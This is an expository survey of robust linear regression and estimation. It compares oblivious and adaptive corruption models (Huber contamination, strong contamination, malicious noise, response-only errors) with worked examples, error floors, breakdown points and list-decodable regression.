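# Oblivious and Adaptive Adversaries in Robust Regression and Estimation

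## Regression, outliers and consistency

Linear regression estimates how an outcome depends on a set of measured quantities, assuming the outcome is a weighted sum of those quantities plus noise. Robust regression does the same when some of the data are wrong. Wrong data come from faulty sensors, typing errors, rare events outside the model's scope, and sometimes people trying to manipulate the estimate.

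The share of wrong outcomes that regression can tolerate depends on what the adversary knew when choosing the errors. If the errors are independent of the measured quantities, a simple estimator converges to the true relation as data accumulate, even when 90% of the outcomes are wrong by amounts of any size. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer, 2020) proved this even for a share of wrong outcomes that approaches 100%. An adversary who sees the measured quantities before choosing the errors can defeat every method by corrupting 50% of the outcomes, because a second line can then be made to fit as many points as the true one.

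### Least squares and the median

The model is y_i = x_i·β* + η_i, for observations i = 1, …, n. The vector x_i contains d covariates, y_i is the response they should explain, β* is the unknown vector of d coefficients, and the noise η_i is the difference between y_i and x_i·β*. For a rented flat, the covariates might be its floor area, storey and distance from the station, and the response its rent. The x_i are the rows of an n × d matrix X, called the design.

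Least squares picks the coefficients β that minimise the sum of the squared residuals y_i − x_i·β. When the noise values are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average squared gap between the fitted values and the true ones is of order σ²d/n, and no estimator improves on that order. Least squares projects the n responses onto the d-dimensional space of vectors Xβ. The noise has variance σ² in each of n directions and the projection keeps d of them, so the remaining noise has a total squared length of about σ²d, which is averaged over n observations. The root-mean-square error is therefore of order σ√(d/n). With ten covariates, σ = 1 and 1,000 observations, it is about 0.1, and halving it takes 4,000 observations.

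This guarantee needs every response to be sound. Here are five points scattered around a line through the origin with slope 2:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| y/x | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

For a line through the origin, the least-squares slope is Σx_i y_i / Σx_i², here 108.2/55, or about 1.97. If someone types the last response as 119.5 instead of 9.5, the slope rises to 11.97. Each unit added to that response adds 5/55 to the slope, so a single bad response can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

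By contrast, the median of the five ratios y/x is 2.0 on the original data and 2.1 after the typing error, and it stays at 2.1 even if the bad response is a million. A median depends only on which side of it each point falls, not on how far away the point is. This protects it only while fewer than half the ratios are wrong. If three of the five are wrong and all lie on the same side of the truth, the median is one of the wrong ones.

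Whether the wrong ratios all lie on the same side depends on what the corrupter knows. Suppose there are 10,000 observations of a single covariate that is positive or negative with equal chance. In 1,000 of them the response is exactly right, and in the other 9,000 it carries an error that the corrupter chose without knowing the x_i. The ratio y_i/x_i equals β* + η_i/x_i. Since the error was chosen without knowing the sign of x_i, the ratio is equally likely to be too high or too low, even if all 9,000 errors are large positive numbers. About 4,500 ratios therefore land above β* and about 4,500 below, with a standard deviation of 47, while the 1,000 exact ratios equal β*. The median misses β* only if the split is off by 500, more than ten standard deviations, so it is practically certain to equal β* exactly.

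A corrupter who sees the x_i can give every error the same sign as its covariate. All 9,000 corrupted ratios y_i/x_i are then too high, so the median ratio is useless as an estimate of the slope. No other estimator solves the problem, because the corrupter can instead set 5,000 responses to 7x_i when the true slope is 2. The data then lie exactly on two lines, with 5,000 points on each, and give no way to tell which line is the true one.

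The coin-toss argument simplifies one that d'Orsi and colleagues use for Gaussian covariates, where the good responses may also be noisy. In several dimensions points have no natural order, and direct generalisations of the median, such as John Tukey's, are usually too slow to compute. Much of the work on regression therefore uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so a distant point has only a bounded effect on the estimate.

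### Consistency and the measures of corruption

An estimator is consistent if its error tends to zero as the sample grows. More precisely, d'Orsi and colleagues require a sequence δ_n tending to zero such that, for every β*, the average squared gap between fitted and true values reaches δ_n with probability at most δ_n. This definition allows the dimension d and the share of good data to change with n, which is necessary for any result about a vanishing share of good data. For example, least squares on clean data is consistent when d stays at 10 but not when d = n/2, because its typical error, σ√(d/n), then stays at about 0.71σ.

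An estimator can be robust without being consistent. Suppose the covariate is always +1 or −1, the noise is Gaussian, and a corrupter who sees the covariates picks a tenth of the observations at random and pushes their ratios of response to covariate far above the rest. The median of all the ratios is then the 56th percentile of the clean ones (0.5/0.9), which lies 0.14σ above the truth. This error is modest, but it does not shrink as observations are added. No estimator can avoid an error of this kind in one standard setting, where each observation, covariates included, has probability ε of coming from an arbitrary distribution. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible error in that setting as order σ(√(d/n) + ε) for Gaussian data with n observations and d covariates. Only the first term shrinks as n grows.

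The contamination fraction ε is the share of observations that the adversary may corrupt, so with ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000 it may corrupt up to about 1,000. The inlier fraction α is the share of observations whose noise is small or zero, so the dataset above, with 1,000 correct responses out of 10,000, has α = 0.1. When every observation is either clean or corrupt, α is roughly 1 − ε, and authors tend to use whichever of ε and α is small. This relation does not always hold. For example, d'Orsi and colleagues count an observation as an inlier if its noise is at most 1 in absolute value, so uncorrupted Gaussian noise with σ = 10 has α of only about 0.08.

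The inlier fraction also determines how much corruption independent of the covariates increases the error. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the best achievable error in that case as σ√(d/n)/(1 − ε), provided this quantity is small. At ε = 0.9 that is ten times the error on clean data, so matching the clean-data error takes a hundred times as many observations.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. The distance matters here because it indicates how much corruption can make one distribution look like the other. Someone who can alter a tenth of the tosses can turn enough heads into tails to make the biased coin look fair, and then no test on the altered tosses can determine which coin produced them. Learning theorists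 also use the distance to define a kind of corruption. For example, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) defines "TV noise", under which the learner draws samples that look clean but come from a slightly wrong distribution.

The phrase "oblivious adversary" has different meanings in other fields. In online learning, it means an opponent who does not react to the learner's past moves, whereas an adaptive opponent, as in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026), does. In streaming algorithms, it means an input stream that does not depend on the algorithm's earlier outputs.

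### Impossible, or not known to be fast

In statistics, a task is called impossible if no estimator succeeds, however long it runs. For example, recovery is impossible when two lines fit the same data equally well. In other tasks the data do determine the answer, but the only known way to find it is an exhaustive search that no computer could finish. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025), a survey of such gaps between what the data determine and what can be computed, uses the example of a group of mutually connected vertices hidden in a random network. In a network of a million vertices, exhaustive search can in principle find a hidden group of a little over 40, but every known algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network needs a group on the order of 1,000.

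Regression also has gaps between what is statistically possible and what known fast algorithms achieve. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where a fraction α of the responses is exactly right and the errors in the rest are independent of the covariates. With d covariates, about d/α observations determine the true coefficients β* exactly, but the best known fast algorithms need about d/α². For d = 1,000 and α = 0.01, that is 100,000 observations against ten million, up to constant factors. The gap closes if the good responses also carry ordinary noise, because every estimator then needs about d/α² observations.

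Nobody can currently prove that no fast algorithm closes such a gap, so researchers instead prove that a broad class of algorithms fails. One such class is statistical query (SQ) algorithms. For each query, an SQ algorithm submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives its average over the data distribution, with an error about as large as an average over m samples would have. It never reads individual observations. Many standard methods, including gradient descent, can work this way. An SQ lower bound is a theorem that every algorithm in the class needs either a huge number of queries or answers so precise that simulating them would take a large sample. For the regression problem with exact inliers, the 2025 paper proves that an SQ algorithm needs either a number of queries that grows faster than any polynomial in d or at least one answer as precise as an average over √d/α²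 samples, up to logarithmic factors.

That result supports the 1/α² dependence but does not account for the whole gap between known algorithms and the theoretical optimum. In the example with 1,000 covariates and α = 0.01, it rules out fast SQ algorithms that use fewer than roughly 300,000 observations and leaves the range from there to ten million open. At α = 0.1 the bound falls below the d/α observations that any method needs, so it adds nothing. The paper's conjecture is that fast algorithms need d/α² observations.

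The other common class consists of estimators and tests that are low-degree polynomials in the data, usually of degree around log n. For example, the number of triangles in a network is a degree-three polynomial in its edges. For many problems such polynomials do as well as the best known fast algorithms, so *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (2026) treats their failure as strong evidence of hardness. Under suitable conditions, a lower bound for one of the two classes carries over to the other.

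Samuel Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that, for sufficiently symmetric problems with a little random noise, the failure of low-degree polynomials implies the failure of all fast algorithms. This would have made the evidence above firmer, but the conjecture is false in its general form. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version that covers algorithms somewhat slower than polynomial time, and Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refuted the polynomial-time version. Mao constructs random networks in which every small set of edges is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish them from truly random networks. Yet a test based on the rank of a matrix can, in time proportional to the size of the input, even after a small constant share of the edges is independently re-randomised. *Expanders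 Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) adds another noisy problem that has a fast algorithm where low-degree predictions suggest exponential difficulty, although that problem lacks the symmetry the conjecture required.

Mao's networks and the problem in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* are both based on algebraic codes, and neither is a regression problem. From an SQ or low-degree lower bound, a researcher still learns that the usual tools will not work and that a faster algorithm would need a new idea. Such a bound is weaker evidence of hardness for problems with exact algebraic structure. Mao points out that Gaussian elimination and lattice-based algorithms can beat low-degree predictions when the data contain no noise, because they use relations that hold exactly. Regression in which the good responses are exactly right has such relations, so its SQ lower bound deserves more caution than a similar bound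 for a problem with noise in every response.

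## What the adversary sees and when it acts

Every guarantee or impossibility proof about corrupted data assumes a particular adversary. The adversary's strength depends on whether it acts before or after the data are sampled, which points it may corrupt, and how.

These choices are separate and can be mixed. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath et al., 2026) ranks three adversaries, each of which may replace εn points. The weakest swaps randomly chosen points for fresh draws from the clean distribution. A stronger one also gets random points but replaces them with draws from a different distribution, which it fixed before seeing the data. The strongest reads the data and then chooses both the points and their new values. A hybrid adversary might pick its points after reading the data but have no control over what replaces them, or get random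 points and replace them with any values it likes.

Even the weakest of these adversaries, which leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, can move any estimator of a Gaussian mean that is optimal on clean data by an amount of order √(εd/n).

### Corruption fixed before the sampling

Peter Huber proposed the standard model in 1964. Under Huber contamination, the observations are independent draws from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution the adversary chooses. Each observation comes from Q with probability ε and from P otherwise. The adversary may know P and the learner's algorithm when it picks Q, but not how the draws will turn out. The number of bad observations is random, averaging 10 with a standard deviation of 3 when n = 100 and ε = 0.1.

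In a total variation shift, the adversary replaces P with any distribution P′ within total variation distance ε of it, and the learner receives n independent draws from P′. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* calls this "TV noise" and describes it as removing a fraction ε of the probability and then adding the same amount elsewhere. Huber contamination can only add probability, which dilutes the clean distribution evenly. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a total variation shift with ε = 0.1 can bring heads down to 50%. Huber contamination with the same ε can bring heads down only to 54%, because nine tenths of the tosses still come from the original coin, and it needs ε = 1/6 to reach 50%.

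An adversary can also remove data without adding any. The learner then draws from P restricted to some event of probability 1 − ε, as when a survey never reaches the richest tenth of households.

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, define an oblivious model in which the adversary corrupts the dataset directly. It picks εn positions and writes a value for each before clean draws fill the rest. Unlike draws from Huber's Q, these values may be correlated. For example, the adversary can place exactly five points at +100 and five at −100 so that they cancel in the average, whereas independent draws would cancel only roughly. Because the adversary picks positions without seeing the data, the clean points it replaces are a random subset, and Canonne and colleagues point out that the model is equivalent to one that only adds points.

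### Corruption that reacts to the sample

Leslie Valiant's malicious noise model, from 1985, gives the adversary partial knowledge of the sample. Examples arrive one at a time, and with probability ε the adversary may replace the current one with anything. It knows every earlier example but none of the later ones. In a variant called strong malicious noise, the adversary sees the whole sample first, but coin tosses still decide which points it may replace.

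In adaptive adding, the adversary reads (1 − ε)n clean points and adds εn points of its own, then a random shuffle hides which are which. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, note that security researchers commonly call adaptive adding data poisoning. In adaptive deleting, the adversary reads n clean points and removes εn of them.

Under strong contamination, the adversary sees all n clean points and replaces any εn of them with anything. In their 2025 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues trace this model to work from 2016, but learning theorists had studied nearly the same adversary since 2002 under the name nasty noise. In the original definition of nasty noise, the number of corrupted points is random and follows a binomial distribution with n trials. The adversary may corrupt more points in samples where corruption does more harm,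 as long as the number has that distribution overall.

Blanc and colleagues illustrate the value of seeing the sample with a contrived algorithm that reads a list of coin tosses and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 100,000 fair tosses, it answers yes about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary, who must choose a slightly different coin in advance, can barely change that rate, but an adaptive adversary, who sees the tosses, can always force a yes by altering at most 50 of them. The two guarantees differ in the order of their quantifiers. Against an oblivious adversary, an algorithm must succeed with high probability for each nearby distribution, whereas against an adaptive one, the sample must with high probability be one on which the algorithm succeeds under every allowed corruption.

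### Corruption of the responses only

In regression, the adversary may have access to the responses but not to the covariates. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) compare several such models. The covariates x_i are Gaussian and stay clean, and a clean response is x_i·β* + z_i, where z_i is ordinary noise.

With oblivious noise, an error γ_i replaces z_i with probability ε, giving y_i = x_i·β* + γ_i, where γ_i is drawn from an arbitrary distribution Q and is independent of x_i. A similar model replaces the whole response, so that y_i = γ_i. The response is then independent of the covariates, but the error is not, since it equals γ_i − x_i·β*. The difference matters when most responses are bad. If a sensor is stuck at zero for 90% of the observations, 90% of the ratios y_i/x_i are zero and so is their median, whatever the true slope. If the sensor instead adds a constant error of 100 to 90%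 of its readings, the coin-toss argument applies and the median still recovers the true slope.

A stronger adversary can make the error depend on the covariates. It chooses in advance a distribution Q_x for every possible value of x, and the response at x_i is drawn from Q_{x_i} with probability ε. In a further version, the probability of corruption also varies with x and only has to average ε, so the adversary can concentrate the corruption on the observations that matter most.

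When the adversary can corrupt only the responses, the data are y = Xβ* + z + Γ, where the outlier vector Γ has at most εn nonzero entries. The strongest such adversary chooses the positions and values of these entries after seeing the whole design X and all the noise z.

### Pricing each change

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give a framework that covers most of these models. A cost function ρ(a, b) sets the price of changing a data point a into b. Leaving a point alone costs nothing, and a forbidden change costs infinity. Each cost function defines two adversaries:

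- The adaptive one sees the clean sample S_1, …, S_n and may turn it into any S′_1, …, S′_n whose average cost, (1/n) Σ ρ(S_i, S′_i), is at most 1.
- The oblivious one replaces P with a distribution P′. It must be possible to draw a pair (a, b) jointly, with a distributed as P and b as P′, so that the expected cost of changing a into b is at most 1. Such a joint draw is called a coupling.

Suppose every change has cost 1/ε. Changing k of the n points then has average cost k/(εn), so the adaptive adversary can change at most εn points, which is strong contamination. The oblivious adversary must ensure that a and b differ with probability at most ε. A coupling with this property exists exactly when P and P′ have total variation distance at most ε, so the oblivious version of strong contamination is total variation shift.

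Other cost functions define other pairs of adversaries. If changing the response costs 1/ε and changing the covariates has infinite cost, both adversaries in the pair can change only responses. For deletion, Blanc and Valiant add a blank symbol to the possible data values and set the cost of turning a point into a blank to 1/ε. For addition, a fraction ε of the sample starts out blank, filling a blank has zero cost, and every other change is forbidden. The oblivious adversary in this additive pair is Huber contamination, and malicious noise and the model of Canonne and colleagues lie between the pair's two adversaries. Blanc and Valiant prove that the two adversaries in every pair are equivalent up to a polynomial increase in the sample size.

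This scheme cannot describe oblivious noise in regression. A cost function assigns a cost to each change separately, so an adversary allowed to corrupt responses can also match each error to its covariates. Oblivious noise requires the errors to be independent of the covariates, which is a condition on the whole dataset that costs on individual changes cannot express.

### Which model includes which

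A model is at least as strong as another if its adversary can imitate the other's. A strong contamination adversary can imitate Huber contamination by replacing each of the n clean points by a draw from Q, independently with probability ε. The points are then independent draws from (1 − ε)P + εQ, exactly as in Huber's model, so a learner cannot tell the difference.

The only obstacle to the imitation is the budget, since the number of heads is random and exceeds εn about half the time. A slightly larger budget makes running out rare. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the number of heads has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 30, so an adversary who may corrupt 1,100 points runs out in fewer than one in a thousand samples. An estimator that withstands strong contamination of 11% therefore withstands Huber contamination of 10%, with a failure probability at most 0.001 higher. Under the original definition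 of nasty noise, the number of corrupted points is itself binomial, so the imitation is exact.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses a coupling to extend the argument to total variation shifts. The adversary replaces each clean point a with a point b drawn from the coupling conditioned on a. Most points stay the same, and the number that change again fluctuates like a binomial count.

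Similar arguments order most of the models, up to such fluctuations:

| Model | When the adversary acts | Which points it affects | What it may do | A stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious noise | Before the sampling, independently of the covariates | Random ones | Add errors to responses | Errors from Q_x |
| Errors from Q_x | Before the sampling | Random ones | Replace responses | Huber contamination |
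| Huber contamination | Before the sampling | Random ones | Replace whole points | Total variation shift, malicious noise |
| Total variation shift | Before the sampling | Chosen kinds of point | Replace whole points | Strong contamination |
| Oblivious model of Canonne and colleagues | Before the sampling | Fixed positions, in effect random | Replace whole points, with correlated values | Adaptive adding |
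| Malicious noise | As points arrive | Random ones | Replace whole points | Strong contamination |
| Outlier vector with X in view | After the sampling | Any εn | Change responses | Strong contamination |
| Adaptive adding | After the sampling | No clean ones | Add εn points | Strong contamination |
| Adaptive deleting | After the sampling | Any εn | Delete them | Strong contamination, with ε/(1 − ε) in place of ε |
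| Strong contamination | After the sampling | Any εn | Replace whole points | None of these |

Some pairs of adversaries cannot be ranked by strength. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the example of Huber contamination and response corruption whose probability varies with x. Huber contamination can produce covariates that the clean distribution would never generate, which a response-only adversary cannot do. But with a single standard Gaussian covariate and ε = 0.1, values beyond ±1.645 make up 10% of the distribution, so the response-only adversary can corrupt every response in the two tails and leave no correct observation with a large covariate. Huber contamination cannot do this because it leaves at least 90% of the clean probability in every region.

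A consistent estimator exists for a small constant ε when the probability of corruption is the same at every x, even if the errors depend on x, but no estimator is consistent when that probability may vary with x.

### One hundred points under five models

Suppose a dataset has 100 observations of a covariate that is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The true slope is 2, the ordinary noise is Gaussian with σ = 1, and ε = 0.1. The estimator is the median of the ratios y_i/x_i. On clean data its error has a standard deviation of about 0.13.

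Under oblivious noise, about ten responses carry an error of, say, +1,000. Their ratios of response to covariate are far too high where the covariate is +1 and far too low where it is −1. If seven are high and three low, the median ratio rises by about 0.06, less than its usual sampling error.

When the errors come from Q_x, the adversary gives each one the same sign as its covariate. All ten or so ratios are then too high, and the median rises by about 0.14.

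**Huber contamination.** The adversary can also invent covariates, for example by making every bad point x = 1,000, y = 0. This does no extra harm to the median of the ratios, which counts each point once, but it breaks median regression, which picks the slope β that minimises Σ|y_i − βx_i|. Median regression is equivalent to a weighted median of the ratios with weights |x_i|, so one such point outweighs the other 99 and makes the estimated slope 0. On the original covariates, which are all ±1, the two estimators are the same.

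**Malicious noise.** The adversary again gets about ten randomly placed points, but it can compare the clean ratios so far with the true slope and add ratios that err in the same direction. Its errors then tend to add to the sampling error, whereas those of a Huber adversary that decided in advance to push upwards will sometimes cancel the sampling error.

Under strong contamination, the adversary finds the ten lowest ratios and replaces them with ten very high ones. The median moves to the 60th percentile of the clean ratios, about 0.25 above the truth. Most of the gain over Huber contamination comes from choosing which clean points to remove, and the adversary doesn't need to see the sample to do that. A total variation shift that moves the lowest tenth of the distribution to the top also raises the median by 0.25 on average.

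### Two meanings of "oblivious"

Authors use "oblivious" for two different restrictions. For Canonne and colleagues and for Blanc and Valiant, an oblivious adversary chooses its corruption without seeing the sample. In the regression literature, including the work of d'Orsi and colleagues, the word means that the errors are independent of the covariates.

The same adversary can therefore be called oblivious in one paper and adaptive in another. An adversary that fixes a distribution Q_x for every x before sampling is sample-oblivious, and in Blanc and Valiant's framework it is a special case of the oblivious response-only adversary. Diakonikolas and colleagues call the same corruption adaptive because the errors depend on x.

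An adversary who never sees the sample can still produce the two indistinguishable lines described earlier, by deciding in advance that each response will be 7x instead of 2x with probability one half. Errors that are independent of the covariates cannot create a second line, but Diakonikolas and colleagues consider independence a restrictive assumption in practice.

Errors can also depend on the sample while being independent of the covariates. For example, a meter might malfunction whenever its own random noise is large. Its errors then depend on the realized noise values z_i, so they are not fixed before sampling. They are still independent of the x_i, so regression theorems that require only this independence apply to them.

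## Why adaptive corruption of half the data defeats every estimator

The earlier example of two indistinguishable lines can be turned into a proof about every estimator. Suppose we have 100 observations of a single nonzero covariate, with every response exactly on the line y = 2x. An adversary who sees the covariates picks 50 observations at random and moves their responses to −3x_i. If the true line were y = −3x instead, an adversary could move 50 randomly chosen responses to 2x_i.

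The covariates have the same distribution in both cases, and a random half of the points lies on each line, so the dataset has the same distribution in both cases too. The output of any estimator, even one with unlimited running time, therefore has the same distribution in both. The true slopes are 5 apart, so no output is within 2.5 of both. If the estimator comes within 2.5 of the true slope with probability p in one case, it does so with probability at most 1 − p in the other. So in at least one case, it misses by 2.5 or more at least half the time.

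The argument works for any sample size and any gap between the slopes. The adversary can put the second line as far away as it likes, so the worst-case error is unbounded. Ordinary noise doesn't help the estimator, because a response keeps its noise when the adversary moves it from 2x_i + z_i to −3x_i + z_i. *Robust Regression via Heuristic Corruption Thresholding and Its Adaptive Estimation Variation* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2019) gives the d-dimensional version, in which the adversary adds x_i·(β′ − β*) to each response it corrupts. The data then fit the false coefficients β′ and the true coefficients β* equally well.

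The adversary used its knowledge of x_i only to set the size of the shift, which is −5x_i in the example and so differs from point to point. It chose its points at random and didn't need to know the noise or the estimator. Without noise, hiding the covariates wouldn't stop an adversary that sees the responses, since multiplying a clean response of 2x_i by −1.5 gives −3x_i.

### Errors that cannot follow x

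An adversary who doesn't know the covariates can't reliably move responses onto the second line, by the coin-toss argument. If each covariate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, adding −5 to 50 responses puts about 25 of them on the second line and the rest on the line y = 7x, on the other side of the true line.

No other choice of errors does better. Suppose noise with distribution E and true slope 2 gave the same distribution of data as noise with distribution E′ and true slope −3. At every x, 2x plus a draw from E would be distributed like −3x plus a draw from E′, so E′ would equal E shifted by 5x. That shift is +5 at x = 1 and −5 at x = −1, so E would have to stay the same when shifted by 10, which no probability distribution does. If E has probability α > 0 at zero, for example, it would also need probability α at 10, 20, 30 and so on, and the total would exceed 1.

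The distribution of the data therefore determines the slope, however few responses are clean.

An adversary who never sees the sample can still build the second line if its errors may depend on the covariates. Under Huber contamination with ε = 1/2, it chooses the contaminating distribution Q to be that of (x, −3x) when the true slope is 2 and that of (x, 2x) when the true slope is −3, with x drawn from the clean distribution. The mixture is the same in both cases. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) therefore restrict Huber's model to ε < 1/2, which is necessary for any bound on the error.

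### The error floor below one half

With ε below one half, the adversary can still make two lines look identical, but only if they are close together. Let P₁ and P₂ be the clean distributions of (x, y) under two slopes, with densities p₁ and p₂, and let t be their total variation distance. The adversary facing P₁ uses its outliers to add probability wherever p₂ exceeds p₁, and the adversary facing P₂ does the reverse. Both mixtures then have the density (1 − ε)·max(p₁, p₂). This density integrates to (1 − ε)(1 + t), which must equal 1, so t = ε/(1 − ε). If t is smaller, both adversaries place their remaining outliers at the same arbitrary points.

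The remaining step is to find how far apart two slopes can be at that distance. Let x be standard Gaussian, let the noise have standard deviation σ, and let the slopes differ by δ. At a given x, the two response distributions are Gaussians whose means are δ|x| apart, and their total variation distance is the probability that a standard Gaussian Z satisfies |Z| ≤ δ|x|/(2σ). Averaged over x, this is the probability that |Z/x| ≤ δ/(2σ). The ratio of two independent standard Gaussians has a Cauchy distribution, so

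t = (2/π)·arctan(δ/(2σ)).

For ε = 0.1, t must be 1/9, which gives δ ≈ 0.35σ. By the same reasoning as with cases A and B, every estimator misses by at least δ/2, about 0.18σ, at least half the time under one of the two slopes, for every n. Least squares reaches a typical error of 0.18σ with about 32 clean observations, so when an adversary controls a tenth of the data, even a much larger sample can't guarantee a smaller typical error than those 32 would give.

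In general, the lower bound on the error is σ·tan(πε/(2(1 − ε))), or about 1.6σε when ε is small. This bound is tight in one dimension, because the median of the ratios y_i/x_i attains it in large samples. The clean ratios follow a Cauchy distribution centered at the true slope with scale σ. If every outlier has a very high ratio, the median of all the ratios is the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile of the clean ones, which differs from the true slope by exactly the lower bound.

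The adversary can force a larger error if it can also remove clean data. When P₁ and P₂ are at total variation distance 2ε, a shift of size ε can turn either one into (P₁ + P₂)/2, which raises the lower bound on the error to σ·tan(πε). The median of the ratios also attains this bound.

| ε | Floor under Huber contamination | Floor under total variation shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.016σ | 0.031σ |
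| 0.05 | 0.083σ | 0.16σ |
| 0.1 | 0.18σ | 0.32σ |
| 0.2 | 0.41σ | 0.73σ |
| 0.3 | 0.80σ | 1.4σ |
| 0.4 | 1.7σ | 3.1σ |
| 0.49 | 16σ | 32σ |

Both floors go to infinity as ε approaches one half, where the two-line construction takes over.

In d dimensions the error floor is still of order σε. One estimator that attains this order chooses the coefficients with the greatest regression depth. The depth of a candidate β is the smallest share, over all directions v, of observations where v·x and the residual y − x·β do not have opposite signs. With one covariate, the deepest candidate is the median of the ratios y/x. In high dimensions nobody can compute the deepest candidate in reasonable time, but Diakonikolas and colleagues list several fast algorithms that come close to its error.

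Because the halfway distribution has the same covariates as the clean data, the larger floor also applies to an adversary that can change only responses, as long as it sees them and chooses which ones to change. The Huber construction needs false covariates. At ε = 0.1 it puts no outliers at x = 0, but outliers make up 12% of the observations at x = ±1 and 29% at x = ±3. An adversary limited to clean covariates and the same corruption probability at every x cannot produce these proportions, and in that setting the 2026 paper gives an estimator whose error is below the floor.

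The argument extends well beyond regression. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) proves that, in any statistical model with a fraction ε of outliers, no estimator can do better than the order of the largest loss between two parameters whose clean distributions are within ε/(1 − ε) of each other in total variation distance. In most problems this loss shrinks to zero only if ε does, so a constant share of outliers rules out consistency. The same comparison gives the number of outliers an optimal estimator can tolerate before its order of error worsens. In regression, the limit is a fraction of about √(d/n), or roughly 1,000 outliers with d = 100 covariates and n = 10,000 observations.

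### The breakdown point

The breakdown point, an older measure of robustness, is the smallest share of outliers that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its value on clean data. It does not measure the size of moderate errors. David Donoho and Peter Huber defined the finite-sample version in 1983. It is 1/n for least squares on n data points and about one half for the median of a list of numbers.

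In regression, the breakdown point has an upper limit for every estimator that is regression equivariant. Regression equivariance means that adding x_i·v to every response adds v to the estimated coefficients. Least squares and median regression both have this property. The limit requires some such condition, because an estimator that always returns zero never breaks down.

The proof uses the two-line construction again. Suppose no d of the covariate vectors lie in a common hyperplane through the origin, and choose a direction v perpendicular to d − 1 of them. Changing the coefficients along v does not change the predictions for those d − 1 observations, so the adversary does not need to corrupt them. It corrupts half of the other n − d + 1, rounded up, by adding t·x_i·v to their responses, for some large number t.

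The resulting dataset differs from the original in as many points as the adversary can change. It differs in no more points than that from the dataset in which every response has moved by t·x_i·v. By equivariance, the estimate on this fully shifted dataset differs from the original estimate by exactly t·v. If that many changes could move an estimate by at most M, these two estimates would be at most 2M apart. But the adversary can make t arbitrarily large, so no such M exists.

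Every regression-equivariant estimator therefore breaks down once the adversary controls ⌊(n − d)/2⌋ + 1 responses, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With n = 100 observations, this is 50 responses for d = 1 covariate, 46 for d = 10 and 26 for d = 50. Peter Rousseeuw's least median of squares, from 1984, picks the coefficients that minimise the median squared residual. Its breakdown point approaches one half when n is large compared with d.

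A high breakdown point is a weak guarantee because it only means that the error stays finite. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation* gives the example of estimating the centre of a Gaussian by taking the median of each coordinate. This estimator has a high breakdown point, but in high dimensions its error under contamination is not optimal, whereas the error of Tukey's multivariate median is.

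### A short list in place of one answer

When the adversary controls most of the data, a learner can still return a list of candidates and guarantee that one of them is close to the truth. In this setting, called list-decodable regression, a fraction α < 1/2 of the observations come from the true model, and the rest are arbitrary in both covariates and response. Raghavendra and Yau (2019), in *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares*, point out that the data may be consistent with 1/α different linear functions, so the list must have at least about 1/α entries. With α = 0.1, the adversary can arrange the data so that ten lines each contain a tenth of the points.

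Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) show in *List-Decodable Linear Regression* that the obvious method, listing every linear function that fits at least αn points, can produce a list exponentially long in d because of outliers. Their remedy is easiest to see when the clean responses are exact and the data split into groups of at least αn points, each fitted perfectly by one linear function. There are then at most 1/α groups, so some group contains at least a fraction α of the clean points. On those points the group's function ℓ agrees with the true one, β*, so x·(ℓ − β*) = 0. If no hyperplane through the origin contains a fraction α of the clean covariates, ℓ must equal β*.

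This condition on the covariates is called anti-concentration. Gaussian covariate vectors satisfy it, since at most d − 1 of them lie in any one hyperplane through the origin. Vectors whose d entries are each 0 or 1 with equal chance can fail it. Suppose the responses are also 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the covariates. Each entry then equals the response in about half of the observations. With α = 1/2, the true model could be "the response equals the first entry", or the same statement about any other entry, so the list needs d candidates. Karmalkar and colleagues prove that anti-concentration is sufficient and, in this sense, necessary.

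Most datasets do not split this neatly. The general method looks for a probability distribution over all sets of αn points that one linear function fits, chosen to use the observations as evenly as possible. A random set from this distribution contains, on average, at least a fraction α of the clean points, so on the order of 1/α draws are enough to find one that determines β*. Searching over such distributions is intractable, so Karmalkar and colleagues replace them with "pseudo-distributions", which convex optimisation can find but which behave like probability distributions only when tested with polynomials of limited degree. The algorithm then computes a candidate for each observation by averaging the functions fitted to the sets that contain it, and returns a random selection of these candidates.

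Raghavendra and Yau start from a similar relaxation but extract candidates differently. Their algorithm repeatedly assumes that particular observations are clean and updates the solution until it concentrates on one linear function.

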